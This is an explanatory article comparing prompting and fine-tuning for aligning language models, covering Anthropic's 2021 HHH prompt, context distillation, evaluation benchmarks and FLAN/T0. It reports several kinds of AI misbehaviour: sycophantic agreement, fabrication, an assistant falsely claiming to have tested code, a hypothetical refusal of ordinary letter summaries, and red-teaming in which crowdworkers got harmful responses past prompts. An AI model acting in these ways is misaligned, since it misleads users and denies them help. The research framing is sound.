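# Prompting compared with fine-tuning as a way to align language models across tasks

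## What prompting and fine-tuning change in a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The probabilities depend on the input text and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A prompt is input text that steers the output without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on chosen examples.

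A developer can write a prompt in an afternoon and correct it the next morning, whereas fine-tuning takes a data set, computing time and access to the model's weights. Since about 2021, researchers have therefore asked whether a prompt alone can make a model follow instructions and behave well across the range of things people ask for, or whether that takes training on a large collection of tasks. The answer depends a good deal on the starting model, what counts as behaving well, and how researchers measure it.

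### One request, five models

Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord that announces a higher rent from March and invites her to a meeting. She types "Summarise this letter in two sentences" below it.

A base model has had only pre-training, in which its developers adjusted its weights to better predict each next token in web pages, books and code. It treats an instruction as more text to complete, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens to Agents* (2026). The tenant who asks for a summary of a letter may get one, but she may equally get a second exercise ("Now write a reply to the landlord"), because letters followed by instructions often come from worksheets. Millière notes in *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, often repeated a bare question or produced variations on it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a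 similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), in which a user who asks for the Moon landing to be explained to a six-year-old might get an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

The base model still gives some probability to a good summary, but the text so far leaves open what sort of document this is. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that one cannot treat a base model's output as a genuine attempt at the task, so a bad output is weak evidence of what the model could do. Good textbooks contain wrong answers so that the author can explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be reproducing that pattern.

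A developer can also put three other letters before the tenant's, each with a two-sentence summary. This is in-context learning. The model reads the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x, where each x is a letter and each y its summary, and the examples make a summary of x the likeliest continuation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) relies on this effect. It gives a base model three worked examples and its instruction-tuned counterpart none, to avoid mistaking a failure to follow the instruction for a failure at the task itself. After summarising the tenant's letter, the model may well continue the pattern by inventing a fifth letter, so the developer has to cut the output off. If the tenant asks instead whether the landlord is allowed to do this, the examples still make a two-sentence summary more likely.

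A model tuned specifically for summaries has trained on thousands of such pairs. It needs no examples and may summarise a letter without any instruction. Whether the summary runs to two sentences depends largely on how long the summaries in the training data were. Millière recalls that before large base models arrived, task-specific tuning was the only way to get the best results, and every task needed its own model. The summary model would probably summarise the tenant's legal question too, or answer it badly, but this would need testing.

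Instruction tuning widens the training data from one task to many. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and a training set that combines many tasks in this way is a task mixture. The mechanics are close to those of pre-training. Chan and colleagues list three differences:

- The data consist of pairs of instruction and response, not running text.
- A chat template, a fixed layout with special markers, shows where the user's turn ends and the response begins.
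- Only errors in predicting the response count towards the adjustment of the weights. Errors in predicting the instruction do not.

The template's markers hardly ever occur in pre-training text, and in the tuning data a successful response always follows them. So when the tenant's request appears inside the template, the most likely continuation is a response that does what she asked. The tuned model will probably write two sentences and stop. It should also be able to handle her legal question, even if the tuning data didn't cover tenancy law. Researchers check this kind of generalisation by testing the model on tasks held out of training.

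Preference training adds judgements of which response is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the standard recipe. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to response y to request x, and training minimises

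−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where people preferred y₁ to y₂ and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other. The language model then practises on fresh requests, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that it started as. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and adjust the weights from the comparisons directly.

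For the tenant, preference training improves on instruction tuning by changing which two sentences she gets. Both models can summarise, but people comparing summaries will tend to prefer one that gives the new rent and the date over one that dwells on the landlord's regards, and preference training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. It also makes other things people like more likely. Barolo mentions sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If the tenant remarks that the increase is surely illegal, a preference-trained model may lean towards agreeing.

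The five cases are harder to separate in practice, especially the base model. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of developers mix instruction data into a late stage of pre-training, before the model counts as fine-tuned. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) adds that nobody can rule out other models' outputs in the training text of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. A base model from 2025 may therefore have been trained on many assistant-like answers. If a prompt then makes it act like an assistant, that behavior is partly due to training, so results from 2021 and 2025 are not directly comparable.

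### A condition and a default

A model with weights θ gives response y to request x with probability p_θ(y | x). Adding a prompt c before the request changes this probability to p_θ(y | c, x) but leaves the weights the same, so removing the prompt restores the original behaviour. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, which changes the probability to p_θ′(y | x). The new behaviour is then the default for every later request, with or without a prompt.

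A prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can read at once, and the model has to process it again for every conversation. Text from the user shares that window and can work against the prompt. Fine-tuning takes up no room there, but Millière reports that carefully written prompts from hostile users can get past its constraints as well as those in a system prompt. The effects of fine-tuning are also harder to confine. Millière describes how it concentrates probability on a narrow range of acceptable answers, which helps with dangerous requests but limits poetry, where the model may write rhymed quatrains for every user.

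Deployed products nearly always combine prompting and fine-tuning. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. When early users of Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat reported disturbing conversations in 2023, the company added lines to the system prompt, including one that told the model to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. According to Millière, the chatbot's behaviour became much more acceptable. This change required no new training, but Bing Chat ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned, and fine-tuning is a large part of why a model follows a list of rules. The success of a system prompt is therefore poor evidence of what prompts can do for a base model. Fine-tuning can also build on prompting, as in context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did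 with one.

Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model's weights. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training it describes "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes a stronger claim, that pre-training supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability and later training mainly selects a format and style. If this is right, a good prompt should be able to select much the same format and style.

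### Three things called alignment

Papers on this subject use "alignment" for at least three achievements, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from running them together.

The most modest achievement is answering in the right form. The output is a reply to the user, in a suitable tone, and it ends when the reply is complete. A harder one is doing what was asked, which in the tenant's case means summarizing the letter in two sentences. General instruction following extends this to requests of any kind, including kinds absent from the prompt's examples and the training data. Another achievement is keeping to values. Millière reports that research has settled on three minimal norms for language models: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Helpfulness overlaps heavily with doing what was asked, but honesty and harmlessness are separate demands that sometimes require the model not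 to do what was asked.

A method can deliver the right form, instruction-following or avoidance of harm without the others. A two-sentence summary of the landlord's letter can be courteous and fluent but misreport what the letter says. A base model can write a perfect summary and then continue into an imaginary comment thread, which completes the task but not in the right form. If the landlord asks the model to rewrite his letter so that the tenant believes she has no right to object, an excellent rewrite follows the instruction but deceives her. A model that declines to summarise any letter about eviction because the topic is sensitive avoids harm but is useless. Form is much the easiest of the three to show in a handful of examples, which is a reason to be careful when someone reports that a short prompt has "aligned" a model.

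Ouyang and colleagues had to choose between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness when these conflicted. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They also used truthfulness as a criterion instead of honesty, because judging honesty would require comparing what the model says with what it believes, which they had no way to determine. When a paper reports a single preference score, that score combines the effects of all these choices.

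### Two meanings of "across tasks"

"Prompting works across tasks" can mean that one fixed prompt works for every task. The developer writes it without knowing what users will ask, and puts the same text before a tenant's letter, a request for a poem and a broken computer program. It can also mean that for each task somebody can find a prompt that works, such as one with three example summaries of letters for the tenant, or one with three corrected programs for the programmer.

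Showing that a model performs well with a separate prompt for each task is very different from showing that it performs well with one fixed prompt across tasks. With a separate prompt per task, a person has already worked out what the task is and shown the model what success looks like. The model still has to perform the task, but it does not have to infer the task from a stranger's wording, which is most of what instruction following involves. Many such successes show that the base model has many abilities, but not that it follows instructions. The fair comparison for a prompt engineered for one task is task-specific tuning. Soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before the input in place of words, sit between the two. The fair comparison for a fixed prompt is instruction tuning on a mixture of tasks.

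Ouyang and colleagues' experiment included both situations. They gave GPT-3 the same prefix for every request to put it into an instruction-following mode. They also evaluated models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself. The customers had already adapted these prompts to a base model, generally by not phrasing them as instructions, so the researchers left the prefix off.

### Win rate, MT-Bench and IFEval

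Most of the numbers in this field come from win rate, MT-Bench or IFEval, none of which tests honesty or harmlessness directly. Win rate and MT-Bench scores reflect such values only as far as the judge takes them into account, and IFEval scores do not reflect them at all.

Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's output. It depends on the opponent, so a model that wins 70% of comparisons against a weak model may be worse than one that wins 45% against a strong model. The judge may be a person but is often another language model. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark described in *RainbowPO* (2024), measures how often a strong model such as GPT-4 prefers a model's outputs to a reference model's.

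The main weakness of using language models as judges is that they reward length. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version above the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length, but it only partly solves the problem. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length requested in the instructions. A method that only makes answers longer can therefore look like an improvement.

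Win rate also doesn't show how large a difference is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points. When forced to choose, the same judges still picked winners, but on many near-equal pairs the winner changed between runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that raw verdicts like these can rank models differently from human votes.

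MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, consists of 80 two-turn conversations, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turn is useful because the model must follow a new instruction while keeping track of its earlier answer. Usually, a judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 as judge agreed with human experts in over 80% of cases, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

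The judge may not know the right answer. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on elementary problems it could solve when given them alone. Providing a reference solution reduced this to 3 of 20. Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but scores still depend on the judge, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge changes. Small gaps between MT-Bench scores from different papers therefore mean very little.

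IFEval uses a short program instead of a judge to check whether a response follows instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 25 types of instruction that can be checked this way and 541 prompts that each contain one or more of them. One type sets a number of sentences, so the tenant's request would nearly fit. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. The loose score also counts responses that pass after the program removes formatting marks or an opening or closing line such as "Sure, here it is".

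The program cannot check whether the answer is any good, so two sentences about the weather would satisfy the tenant's length limit. The list of 25 constraint types is also short enough to train for, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) argues that most developers' models have overfitted to it. The paper introduces 58 new types of constraint. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on them, while many much smaller models scored above 80% on IFEval.

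Pyatkin and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for meeting checkable constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They observe that models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint over the task. For example, if asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, such a model will spoil the recipe rather than repeat a word.

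## One general prompt for a base model: Anthropic's 2021 experiment

In 2021 Anthropic, then a newly founded AI company, ran one of the earliest and cleanest tests of a single fixed prompt on base models. It had a family of base models and no instruction-tuned versions of them. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put the same long prompt before every request and measured how helpful, honest and harmless the models became. They called this naive prompting and intended it as a baseline for judging methods that require more resources.

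The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). All had trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books, with about 10% Python code. Text written by chatbots was still rare on the web, so unlike a base model of 2025, these models probably learned little of their assistant-like behaviour from chatbots' answers in their training data.

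### Fourteen invented conversations

Two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote the 4,600-word prompt ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations to tune it against. The GitHub account jareddk published the full text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. A short preamble describes an assistant that tries to be polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable" but doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. Fourteen invented conversations follow. One user asks whether spaghetti water needs salt, another wants a physics abstract explained, and a third has had a tingling hand for three weeks. In the last conversation, the user asks for a paraphrase of a paragraph, then for a one-sentence version, then for a mention of the stairwell, which is similar to the tenant's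 request for a two-sentence version of her landlord's letter.

No user in the fourteen conversations asks for help with anything dangerous, so the assistant never refuses such a request. It comes closest to refusing when a user demands to know whether women should be housewives. The assistant declines to give a verdict on a contested moral question and instead reports the United Nations' position on women's rights.

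These conversations share a layout and a manner but not a task, whereas three letters with three summaries all show the same task. The experiment tests whether a model will carry the layout and manner over to requests of any kind.

### Better choices on harm without a demonstration

The team wrote about 50 test items each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a similar number for other behaviours, around 200 in all. Each item pairs a request with a better and a worse response. The model doesn't write anything in this test. For each response a to a query q, the researchers computed

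I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)],

which measures how much more probable the query makes the response. The model was right if the better response had the higher value. Dividing by P(a) matters because a long response has a low probability whatever the question, and would otherwise tend to lose to a short one.

Larger models scored higher even without the prompt, since the items partly tested ability. The prompt raised accuracy and made it increase faster with model size. Harmlessness also improved, which Askell and colleagues describe as a form of generalisation. The prompt's fourteen conversations include no refusals of harmful requests, so refusal was like a task held out of training data. The assistant in them goes along with nearly everything, so if in-context learning only copied its examples, the prompt should have left harmlessness unchanged or made it worse.

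The likely explanation is that the conversations are evidence about who is speaking. In ordinary text, someone who is polite, careful about facts and patient with a stranger's medical worry seldom goes on to help with a crime, so showing those traits makes it less likely that the speaker will. Askell and colleagues write that the prompt gives the AI a "personality", and they observed models avoiding harmful behaviour in conversation as well as in the test. They found the result mildly encouraging but unsurprising, because larger models are generally better at inferring what a context implies.

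Two things weaken the result. Olsson and Kaplan also helped write most of the test items, so the prompt and the test reflect much the same idea of good behaviour, even though the prompt came first. And ranking a good response above a bad one is easier than writing a good one. The models did best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found a bit ironic because the same models fabricated information when people used them as assistants.

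They therefore added TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. The researchers first trained the prompt's effect into the weights, by a method described below. On the multiple-choice version, this slightly improved the largest models, and larger models now seemed to do better than smaller ones. A prompt made of sample questions from TruthfulQA itself improved scores much more than the general prompt did.

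The third test measured toxicity. The researchers took 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labeled "toxic", sampled 25 short continuations of each and scored them with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became large at around 13 billion parameters.

But this comparison favors the prompt. The plain model received only the sentence opening, while the prompted model received it inside a dialogue in which the user asks for a completion that says "something non-toxic" and the assistant agrees. Some of the reduction may come from that request. If so, the fourteen conversations may have done little more than enable the model to follow an instruction.

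### How much the other thirteen conversations add

Contractors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, also compared the models directly. They chatted about anything they liked, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The team collected about 6,000 of these choices.

The test included no unprompted model, because one would probably have strayed from the dialogue format and failed to stop at the end of its turn. The closest thing to a control was a prompt with one example conversation. The full prompt, which had thirteen more, did modestly better, winning 56% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion.

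Model size made a much larger difference. When both models had the full prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model beat the 200-million-parameter one in 84% of comparisons. It beat the 13-billion-parameter model in only 55%, but Askell and colleagues doubt that the two were nearly equal. They attribute the narrow margin to the contractors' limited training and their incentive to finish quickly.

One conversation in the prompt is apparently enough to get the right form. The other thirteen add something to the content, but hurried judges could barely see the difference. The small gap therefore shows how much of a prompted model's appeal can come from form alone, but it doesn't show that the longer prompt was nearly useless.

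### What the prompt costs in ability

An alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers make it better behaved. A long prompt about spaghetti and poetry might well distract a model from a programming problem. To find out, Askell and colleagues tested models they had trained further on Python code on HumanEval and QuixBugs, in which a model writes short functions and a program checks whether they work. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better.

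The conversations may not account for the whole gain. The prompted version also put the coding problem in a dialogue, where the assistant began its reply by saying it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Code that people describe this way is probably correct more often than other code, so the claim itself may have made the model more likely to write correct code.

On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly at every model size. Changes in spacing and punctuation affected the score far more than the prompt did.

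Like prompting, training reduced the accuracy of small models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to Anthropic's models and measured their average accuracy on seven standard tests. Without worked examples, small models lost accuracy and those with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained. With examples, the larger models scored about the same as before training. Conclusions about either method drawn from small models alone would therefore have been misleading.

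### Context distillation

The prompt also filled most of the models' 8,192-token context window, leaving about 1,500 tokens for anything else. Fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations and then omitting the prompt would free that space, but Askell and colleagues use a toy example to show why this has a different effect from prompting.

Fine-tuning a model on a context C moves its distribution P(X) over texts towards C itself, whereas prompting it with C gives P(X | C), the distribution over what comes after C. For example, if C is the numbers from 1 to 63, a model prompted with C gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number, then to 65. A model fine-tuned on C learns to predict texts that resemble C, and these begin with 1. It will quickly pick up the pattern if a prompt starts counting, but no amount of training on C teaches it to begin at 64 without a prompt. Similarly,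 a model fine-tuned on the fourteen conversations predicts a text like those fourteen, while a model prompted with them predicts a fifteenth, with a new user and the same assistant.

Context distillation trains the second kind of expectation into the weights. Let p₀ be the original model and p_θ the model in training. The aim is for p_θ(X), with no prompt, to equal p₀(X | C). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so training minimises

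L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)) = Σ_X p₀(X | C) log [p₀(X | C) / p_θ(X)],

which is zero only when the two agree. Splitting the logarithm gives two terms. One, Σ p₀(X | C) log p₀(X | C), doesn't contain θ, so training can ignore it. The other is −Σ p₀(X | C) log p_θ(X). This is the ordinary pre-training loss, except that the prompted model's probabilities take the place of text that people wrote. Nobody has to write further examples of good behaviour, because the prompted model supplies the targets.

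Nobody can sum over all possible texts, but the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence breaks up into one term for each position t:

Σ_v p₀(v | C, x_<t) log [p₀(v | C, x_<t) / p_θ(v | x_<t)],

where v runs over the vocabulary and x_<t is the text up to that point. The exact loss would average these terms over texts that the prompted model itself might write. Askell and colleagues averaged over existing text instead, half of it general pre-training data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. This changes how much each text counts, but a model that matched the prompted one everywhere would still bring the loss to zero.

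They ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over this text once and stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, with all other tokens grouped into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The smaller models therefore learned from a prompted model much larger than themselves, an advantage the prompt alone could not have given them.

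The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the evaluations. They did better than models fine-tuned directly on the fourteen conversations, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers put two short example conversations before the test items. That fits the counting example, since two conversations are enough to show that the text is a series of dialogues. Contractors still preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, though the paper's table of win rates gives 54% for both sizes tested. Askell and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that distillation loses something.

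The same fourteen conversations worked better as a prompt than as training data. Askell and colleagues suggest that with very little data, prompting may be qualitatively as well as quantitatively better. If so, the case for fine-tuning depends on its ability to use far more data than fits in a context window. Context distillation changes the weights but gets all its information about good behaviour from a prompt. Bai and colleagues call it "much more like simple prompting" than like the supervised fine-tuning other developers used.

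### What became of the method

Anthropic first used the distilled 52-billion-parameter model to collect human preferences and as the starting point for RLHF. For its next major paper on training for harmlessness, *Constitutional AI* (2022), it dropped distillation and started RLHF directly from pre-trained models. The paper says Anthropic made this change because reinforcement learning improved models so much more than distillation did.

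Later work has put the method to other uses. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it as self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student and only the teacher sees the context, which can be a system prompt or a document whose contents the model should know. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the approach from Askell and colleagues through work of 2022 and 2025, and notes that every new context still needs its own training run, which is too slow for interactive use. It instead trains a single mapping once, which can then absorb any new context without a separate run.

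*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on its own responses instead of the human-written passages used in 2021. If a student trained on those passages makes a mistake in its own answer, it may have to continue from text unlike any of them. In the newer method, the student generates a response y to a request x without the context C, and is trained on that response by minimising D_KL(p_θ(y | x) ‖ p_teacher(y | C, x)). This reverses the order of the distributions in the 2021 loss, so the new loss penalises responses that the student tends to generate but that are improbable under the teacher, which is given the context.

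Restoring the original prompt can also harm a model distilled to work without it. In *When Context Returns* (2026), restoring the context lowered the student models' accuracy in most of the settings tested and turned some right answers wrong. A developer who distils a system prompt and then leaves it in place as a precaution may end up with a worse model.

### Why its authors expected limits

Askell and colleagues thought prompting would align models better than they had first expected, but not fully. One reason is that a prompt only selects among kinds of text that pre-training has made probable. A prompted model may therefore produce a blend of its training data and never do better than the best of it.

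Askell and colleagues were also worried about honesty. In one of the fourteen conversations, a user asks about the 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant replies that its memory is hazy and suggests a search engine, and when pressed it gives a result with question marks. A person wrote these replies, so a model that imitates them may learn that assistants sound unsure about obscure elections, rather than learning to be unsure when its own answer is unreliable. Askell and colleagues also want a model to be honest about its abilities, and they give the example of one that implies it can book a flight when it can't. Their coding test unintentionally includes another example, in which the assistant claims to have tested a function, though no model in the experiment could have done so. The instructions to contractors, which jareddk published with the prompt, warned that the AI might make up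 information and website addresses.

This objection also applies to preference training, although less directly, because human feedback, like a prompt, can favor an honest manner over honesty. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on their contractors' choices. The best of these picked the better response in 86% of the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness items, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another research group. It scored far higher than any prompted or distilled model. Yet its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, in which it rated a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The contractors themselves often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work.

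Askell and colleagues expected future models to go through several kinds of training after pre-training, and thought that prompts designed for models trained only to predict text might not work as well on them.

### The prompt under hostile use

None of these evaluations involved anyone trying hard to make the model misbehave. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a test that did. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who tried to get harmful responses from Anthropic's models in 38,961 conversations. The workers didn't know which model they were talking to. There were four types of model, each in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

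| Type of model | What the researchers added | Harmlessness score as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | One example conversation | Flat |
| Prompted | The fourteen conversations | Flat, with little difference from plain |
| Rejection sampling | A reward model that picks the 2 least harmful of 16 responses from the prompted model | Flat, but high at every size |
| RLHF | Training from the prompted model towards the same reward model's scores | Rises, and matches rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters |

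The prompt made no discernible difference to how often the workers thought they had succeeded. The reward model rated the prompted model with 52 billion parameters slightly more harmful than the plain one. Ganguli and colleagues were surprised, given the earlier results on toxicity, and suggest that fixed sentence openings are a gentler test than a conversation with a determined person. The explicit request for non-toxic text in the earlier test may also help explain the difference. The control matters here, as it did in the contractors' comparisons in 2021, because the plain model already had one example conversation. The experiment therefore measured what the longer prompt added to a short one.

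The evidence for RLHF calls for caution because the researchers scored the conversations with the same reward model they had used to train the RLHF models. The workers' own ratings avoid this problem, and they show no clear trend with size for any type of model. Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack by either measure, though Ganguli and colleagues attribute this partly to evasive answers. All four types of model still produced harmful responses. Success was also hard to define. When three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for differences between workers.

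The prompt very likely gave way because it shares the context window with the attacker's messages, so each hostile turn makes the text look less like a continuation of the prompt's fourteen conversations with a considerate assistant. RLHF had trained on such attacks. Bai and colleagues report about 42,000 comparisons from attacks on the distilled model alone, in which workers marked one of two responses as more harmful. Because the prompt contained no attacks, the experiment can't show whether a prompt that included some refusals would have held up better.

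Rejection sampling was the most resistant of the four, even though its responses came from the prompted model with its weights unchanged. A second model only chose among sixteen attempts, so the prompted model usually produced some that were much less harmful than its typical response. It was able to answer harmlessly, if often evasively, but the prompt did not make it do so reliably when someone was trying to get a harmful response.

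## Fine-tuning on many tasks at once: FLAN, T0 and their successors

Askell and colleagues had only fourteen conversations to train on, and they got more from a prompt than from fine-tuning. In the autumn of 2021, two other teams fine-tuned models on far more data than would fit in any prompt. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a model trained at Google. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, a model from BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers.

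The FLAN and T0 teams built their training examples from existing datasets, which researchers had spent years labelling for particular problems, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each team turned these datasets into instructions and trained one model on many of them at once.

Sanh and colleagues started from a common explanation of why base models can do tasks at all, which is that web text contains many implicit examples of them. A trivia site that lists questions with their answers, for instance, is training data for question answering. If models learn tasks incidentally during pre-training, training them on tasks explicitly might achieve as much with a much smaller model.

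### From a labelled row to an instruction

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each row of an inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. A row about the tenant's letter might have the premise "The rent goes up in March", the hypothesis "The tenant will pay more in April" and the label 0, meaning that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Label 1 means that the hypothesis may or may not be true, and label 2 means that it contradicts the premise.

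A template is a form of words with gaps for the premise and hypothesis, plus a rule for turning the label into a word. Several templates turn one row into several training examples:

| What the template does | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the original question | If "The rent goes up in March" is true, is it also true that "The tenant will pay more in April"? | yes |
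| Adds the allowed answers | The rent goes up in March. Can we conclude that the tenant will pay more in April? Choose from: yes, maybe, no. | yes |
| Turns the task round | Write a sentence that follows from "The rent goes up in March". | The tenant will pay more in April. |

The wording in the top row is close to one of Sanh and colleagues' templates. Both teams also reversed some tasks for variety, for example by using a dataset of film reviews to also teach the model to write a review.

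Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their 62 datasets, and most of the templates were a single sentence long. BigScience collected its templates from 36 volunteers and encouraged them to vary the style, as long as a fluent English speaker new to the task would understand the template. In one template for spotting duplicate questions, the user says she is an administrator of Quora and asks whether she can merge two posts.

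The datasets vary so much in size that the largest would swamp the rest if every example counted equally. FLAN's recipe keeps at most 30,000 examples from any dataset and draws from dataset i, which has nᵢ examples, with probability

pᵢ = min(nᵢ, 3000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3000).

A dataset of 30,000 examples therefore comes up 12 times as often as one of 250, not 120 times as often.

### Holding out a whole kind of task

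If a model trains on one inference dataset and then does well on another, it may only have learned inference. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted their datasets into twelve groups by task type and held out a whole group at a time. To test inference, they also left the paraphrase datasets out of training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to inference. They then tested the model zero-shot, giving it an instruction but no worked examples. Each held-out group needed its own training run, so FLAN is a set of models, each trained on a different selection of groups.

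Sanh and colleagues trained their main model once and held out four types of task: inference, choosing the right ending for a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling word senses apart. They picked inference partly because people can do it without being taught.

Both teams admit that sorting tasks into types is a matter of judgement. Datasets of "common sense", for example, range from school science to American cultural norms. A held-out group may therefore have a lot in common with the training groups, which would make the test less strict.

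In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built a much larger collection with the help of 88 contributors. It has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with task definitions that average 57 words, far longer than FLAN's instructions. They held out twelve types for testing and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English tasks for training. Their model, Tk-Instruct, normally reads two worked examples as well as the definition, so its main results aren't zero-shot.

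Google then extended FLAN to more than 1,800 tasks and to its largest base model, PaLM, in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*. Wei and Tay (2022) summarise this work in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute*. Tuning the largest model took 0.2% of the computation used for pre-training.

### Results against prompted base models

| Model | Parameters | Training tasks | Result on held-out tasks against the untuned base model |
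|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 137 billion | 62 datasets, less the held-out group | Better on most datasets |
| T0 | 11 billion | 39 datasets | Better on all 11 datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 757 tasks | 62.0 against 30.2 for overlap with reference answers |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | Over 1,800 tasks | Better on average over four sets of tests |

Wei and Tay report a 10% gain for a version of PaLM that also had some extra pre-training, so tuning doesn't account for all of the gain.

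Tk-Instruct has the most striking margin over prompting, but part of it comes from a weak baseline. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the output in the same order. With a task definition and two examples in its prompt, the untuned T5 model scored 30.2, only 1.7 points more than copying the answer from one of the examples. T5 had been trained mainly to fill gaps in text, and even the version used here, which had further training on continuing text, made little use of a prompt. GPT-3 was a fairer test of prompting. It scored 45.0 with the same prompt, 17 points below Tk-Instruct, which has about a sixteenth of the parameters.

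FLAN's base model couldn't handle plain instructions, so Wei and colleagues gave it the prompts that GPT-3's developers had used. With its best template for each dataset, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but it beat GPT-3 with worked examples on only 10. In translation it usually lost to GPT-3 with examples. In 2021, then, examples in a prompt could make up for much of the lack of fine-tuning, though someone had to supply them for every task.

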